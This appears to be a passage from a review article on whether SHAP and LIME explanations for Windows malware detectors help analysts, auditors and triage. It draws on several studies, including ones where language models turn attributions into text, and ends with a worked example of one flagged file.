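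The remaining pitfalls mostly concern how researchers measure performance, so attributions provide little evidence about them, with two partial exceptions. A list of important features shows an attacker what to change first, which helps in planning a realistic test. Attributions can also suggest that a complicated model is doing something simple. Arp and colleagues found that a neural network for spotting vulnerable code gave much of its weight to brackets and number symbols. At the same false-alarm rate, a linear model with 18 times fewer parameters caught 96% of the vulnerabilities, compared with the network's 82%.

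Researchers need to know when each file first appeared to avoid mixing past and future data. Raff and Kapoor tested whether a model could estimate this date from the file itself, for researchers who lack access to a scanning service's records. On the main test set, half of their best model's predictions were wrong by more than 160 days, in a dataset that covers little more than a year. None of their methods could put the files in a useful order. The best method ordered 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

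Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose dividing the data by malware family instead, so that the test malware comes from families the detector has never seen. A detector can't pass this test just by memorising the traits of particular families. But benign programs don't belong to malware families, so if they all come from Windows folders, the detector can still tell them from malware by recognising Microsoft files.

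## Can a malware analyst rely on these explanations?

Whether an analyst can rely on these explanations depends on the task. People use attributions to audit a detector before deployment, to sort alerts, and to explain what a suspicious file does, and an attribution that works for one of these tasks can be useless for another.

For an audit, the attribution has to be faithful to the detector, but it doesn't have to reveal anything about malware. A list of header fields is therefore a good result. If the checksum or the linker version changes thousands of scores, the auditor has found a weakness to test before an attacker finds it.

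An analyst who has more alerts than they can investigate needs a reliable probability that each file is malicious, so they can start with the riskiest. An attribution helps them sort alerts only if they can read it in seconds and it sometimes changes what they do next.

Explaining a file means describing what the program does and, ideally, where in the code it does it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting* (Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2023) calls the characteristics of a file low-level explanations and types of malicious activity high-level ones. Header fields are low-level and rarely lead to a high-level explanation. A zero checksum, for example, doesn't show what a program does.

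Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues found a similar division when they interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Ten wanted explanations to check whether a model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event behind an alert. Fifteen expected highlighted features to help, although only three had seen them in a tool. But the example feature in the interviews was a file's contact with a known attacker's server. That feature describes behaviour, so the practitioners might have been less keen on one like the linker version.

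### SHAP charts that analysts rarely opened

Field tests with working analysts are rare. In the closest one, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added TreeSHAP charts to the software of an incident response team with eleven analysts. The detector classified PDF files and macros, not Windows programs. Each chart showed the ten features that contributed most to the prediction.

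The researchers logged the team's clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The detector raised 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further investigation. They opened an older explanation display for two of the nine events before the change and the new chart for two of the eight events after it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the charts did not improve accuracy, but their data are not enough to tell whether they did. The logs record whether an analyst agreed with the detector, not whether the analyst was right, and they cover only four events in which an analyst opened an explanation. The data better support the finding that analysts rarely used the charts.

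Some of it came from the design, which put the chart behind a menu in a separate program. Some analysts had also missed the training. But the analysts had other evidence readily available, including the suspicious file itself, and checking the detector's reasoning was not part of their job. The researchers had assumed that understanding the model would help with triage, which they now call "a false premise".

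They then interviewed the three people who looked after the model, who had more use for the tool. Their work is close to an audit, since it includes finding wrong predictions, choosing new training files and deciding whether the model needs new features. But they also asked for information the chart lacked, including the model's confidence, definitions of obscure feature names, and the part of the document that had triggered each feature.

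### More confidence, but no better decisions

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment on fraud, credit and similar risks. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP.

None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. Their estimated effects on the odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. However, conditional SHAP raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58%, and two other versions had effects nearly as large. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may stop questioning the model, a problem known as automation bias. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening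 and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also lists the opposite problem, in which analysts distrust a model because they can't see how it works.

The experiment also gives a reason not to choose an explanation method by its faithfulness score alone. Participants found SHAP with an all-zero baseline the least clear of the eight versions, although it did best in the deletion test and an auditor might still prefer it.

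Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from an explanation. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware expert SHAP's top features for their PDF detector. Some of them, such as "author_dot", interested the expert, who had never thought of them as signs of malware. That feature might be a real clue or an artefact of the PDF collection. SHAP can't distinguish the two, so the expert could start looking for an artefact in other files.

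### What experts look at instead

Aonzo, Han and colleagues built an online game to find out what evidence people use in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023). Each of the 110 players, 38 of them experts, had an hour to classify 20 Windows files. Every file started with a blank report, and players used points to reveal one set of features at a time, such as imports or network traffic. The researchers also trained a random forest and a neural network on 21,944 reports of the same kind and ranked the feature sets with SHAP.

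| Rank | Random forest | Neural network | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resources | Resources | Network traffic |
| 2 | Services | Sections | Processes |
| 3 | Header metadata | Network traffic | File system activity |
| 4 | Network traffic | DLLs loaded at run time | Signature |
| 5 | Signature | Header metadata | Registry changes |
| 13 (last) | Processes | Processes | Resources |

The resource section ranked first even though the models also had access to runtime behaviour. One likely reason is that static features are nearly always present, while runtime evidence is often incomplete. In 83% of the reports, at least one kind of runtime evidence had missing values, because few programs use everything Windows offers.

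The resource section was a reasonable choice because malware often hides extra programs or large blocks of data there, as one of the 20 files did. But 96% of the experts who classified that file correctly never looked at its resources. A SHAP chart would have directed them to something suspicious that they didn't need for a correct classification.

Aonzo and colleagues also retrained the models on the experts' favourite features and gave them only the evidence that the five best experts had chosen to see for each file. With a pool of seven feature sets, each model classified 5 of the 13 files correctly, while the experts had classified all 13 correctly. The setup partly explains the models' lower score, because the researchers filled in every missing value with the most common one, whereas a person can look up a strange domain name.

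The players never saw the SHAP rankings, so the game doesn't test whether explanations help. Studies comparing explanations with reverse engineering are small too. Coull and Gardner disassembled six ransomware samples, and Xu and colleagues compared heatmaps with known malicious code in four files. None of these studies measured whether attributions for a Windows detector make analysts faster or more accurate.

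*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) used a suitable study design for security alerts. In it, 12 analysts and 12 students each handled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation, in rotating order. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. A version for Windows files would also need cases with no explanation and cases with a deliberately wrong one, to measure misplaced trust.

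### Turning SHAP values into sentences

Analysts who don't read charts might read text. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, Gravereaux and Islam (2025) trained TinyLlama, a small language model, to explain the scores of an EMBER detector. They summed each file's TreeSHAP values by feature group and produced a reference text giving the direction and strength of the top five groups. They used 1,000 files for training and 50 for testing.

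They retrained the whole model once and also tried LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table compares full retraining with the LoRA version they recommend, which is about 80% smaller. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the reference.

| Measure | Full retraining | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word sequences shared with the reference) | 0.017 | 0.016 |
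| ROUGE-1 (single words shared with the reference) | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.754 | 0.648 |

This study used SHAP's output as the correct explanation. The language model could therefore get a perfect score by rewording that output accurately, even if SHAP gave weight to an artefact. The prompt already contained the top five groups, so the model didn't have to work out anything about the program.

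The rewording is hard to judge from these scores. Gravereaux and Islam reasonably attribute the very low BLEU scores to the many valid ways of phrasing an explanation. Semantic similarity allows for different phrasing, but it can be high for two sentences that differ only in whether a feature pushed the detector towards malware or benign. One published text describes high-entropy sections as "indicating secrecy", in a file the detector scored as almost certainly benign. SHAP values contain no such interpretation. No analysts took part, so the conclusion that the texts improve trust is untested.

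Ali (2026) used a different check in the master's thesis *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*. Ali gave two small language models the top LIME or SHAP features and a glossary of what unusual values might mean. The models wrote 96 texts for analysts, managers and end users, and Ali counted how many of the top five feature names appeared in each. The analyst texts included 51% of the names on average. The other texts included none, because their prompts asked for plain language.

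A text can name a feature and still get it wrong, so this measure doesn't establish accuracy either.

### Comparing explanations with known behaviour

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes a stricter check as part of a triage system that works on EMBER2024 feature vectors and produces one record per file.

The record starts with the detector's score, calibrated so that about 80% of the files scored 0.8 should be malicious. The system ranks each week's files by this calibrated score. The record then lists the top features and, where possible, their translations into entries from two catalogues of malicious behaviour, MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog. For example, an imported encryption function might translate into encrypting data, while a checksum has no translation.

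Let $M$ be the behaviours that the features point to and $R$ the behaviours already listed for the file in the dataset. The consistency score is

$$C = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

If the features point to three behaviours, the dataset lists five, and two match, the score is 4/8, or 0.5.

The listed behaviours come from capa, a tool that uses rules to recognise what a program can do. An explanation therefore counts as correct if it agrees with capa's analysis of the file, but Alharbi and Syed accept that this agreement shows plausibility, not correctness.

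An unfaithful explanation could score higher than a faithful one. Suppose a detector relies entirely on the checksum. A faithful attribution lists the checksum, which matches no behaviour, so the system reports the file as "not interpretable from available features". A wrong attribution that lists an encryption import could get a high score. The verdict can also be wrong when the score is high, because a harmless backup program may encrypt files. The plan includes two useful safeguards. One shuffles the links between features and behaviours to measure how much agreement arises by chance, and the other tests whether the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones among the top-ranked files.

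The system also monitors drift, the gradual change in files that makes a trained detector less reliable. It flags individual files whose scores are untrustworthy and weeks in which scores or features have shifted. These warnings may be more useful than the attribution to an analyst sorting alerts.

The paper proposes a test on 540,000 files from the 12 weeks after the training period, but it reports no results. One planned measure, how much of the weekly queue an analyst must review to find 90% of the malware, suits triage well. Experts will rate the output only if the project gets ethics approval.

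*Malaika* (2026) explains individual files without reference to the detector's score. Its language-model agents locate evidence in the program, then match it to ATT&CK behaviours, and a reviewer component filters out doubtful matches. Without the reviewer, the system found slightly more real behaviours but reported more false ones. An analyst can check the report against the evidence it cites, which isn't possible with a SHAP value for a header field.

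### One file, worked through

One of the files in Ali's thesis shows how far a feature list can take an analyst. The detector called it malicious with 87% confidence, and LIME supplied five top features:

| Feature | Value | What the value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Linker version, major and minor (two features) | 2 and 50 | The header gives the linker version as 2.50 |
| Relocations | 0 | The file lacks the data Windows needs to load it at a different address |
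| DLL characteristics | 0 | The program has not switched on optional protections such as a random load address |
| Debug information | 0 | The file has no debugging data |

The language model's text for analysts lists "the presence of relocations" and debug information as suspicious, but the zeros mean that both are absent. It describes the 50 as a strange value, although it is only the second half of a version number. It also suggests that the author may have tried to hide code.

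An analyst can conclude from the list that, according to LIME, these header fields influenced the score, and that they fit a program built with an old or unusual tool. The five fields may amount to one clue. A program without relocations can't load at a random address, so two of the zeros go together, and the choice of build tool could explain the rest. The list omits the features' weights, so it doesn't show which mattered most or whether all of them pushed the score towards malicious.

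Nothing in the list shows hidden code, theft or encryption. The 87% is also not the chance that a file like this is malicious in practice, because half of Ali's test set was malware. The reported rates imply that the detector caught 147 of 150 malicious files and flagged 6 of 150 benign ones. At those rates, if 1% of incoming files were malicious, only about one in five flagged files would be malware. The text for end users still said to delete the file immediately.

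The analyst should next check whether the file has a valid signature and whether its imports and section entropy suggest packing. Running the file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, would show its network traffic and the processes it starts. Experts in the game valued this evidence most. If any of this behavior looks malicious, the analyst can disassemble the code responsible.

An auditor would instead use the same list to test the detector. They could change the linker version in a copy of the file and score it again, then score a batch of harmless programs built with the original file's linker. If the detector flags many of those, it has probably learned to recognise the build tool.
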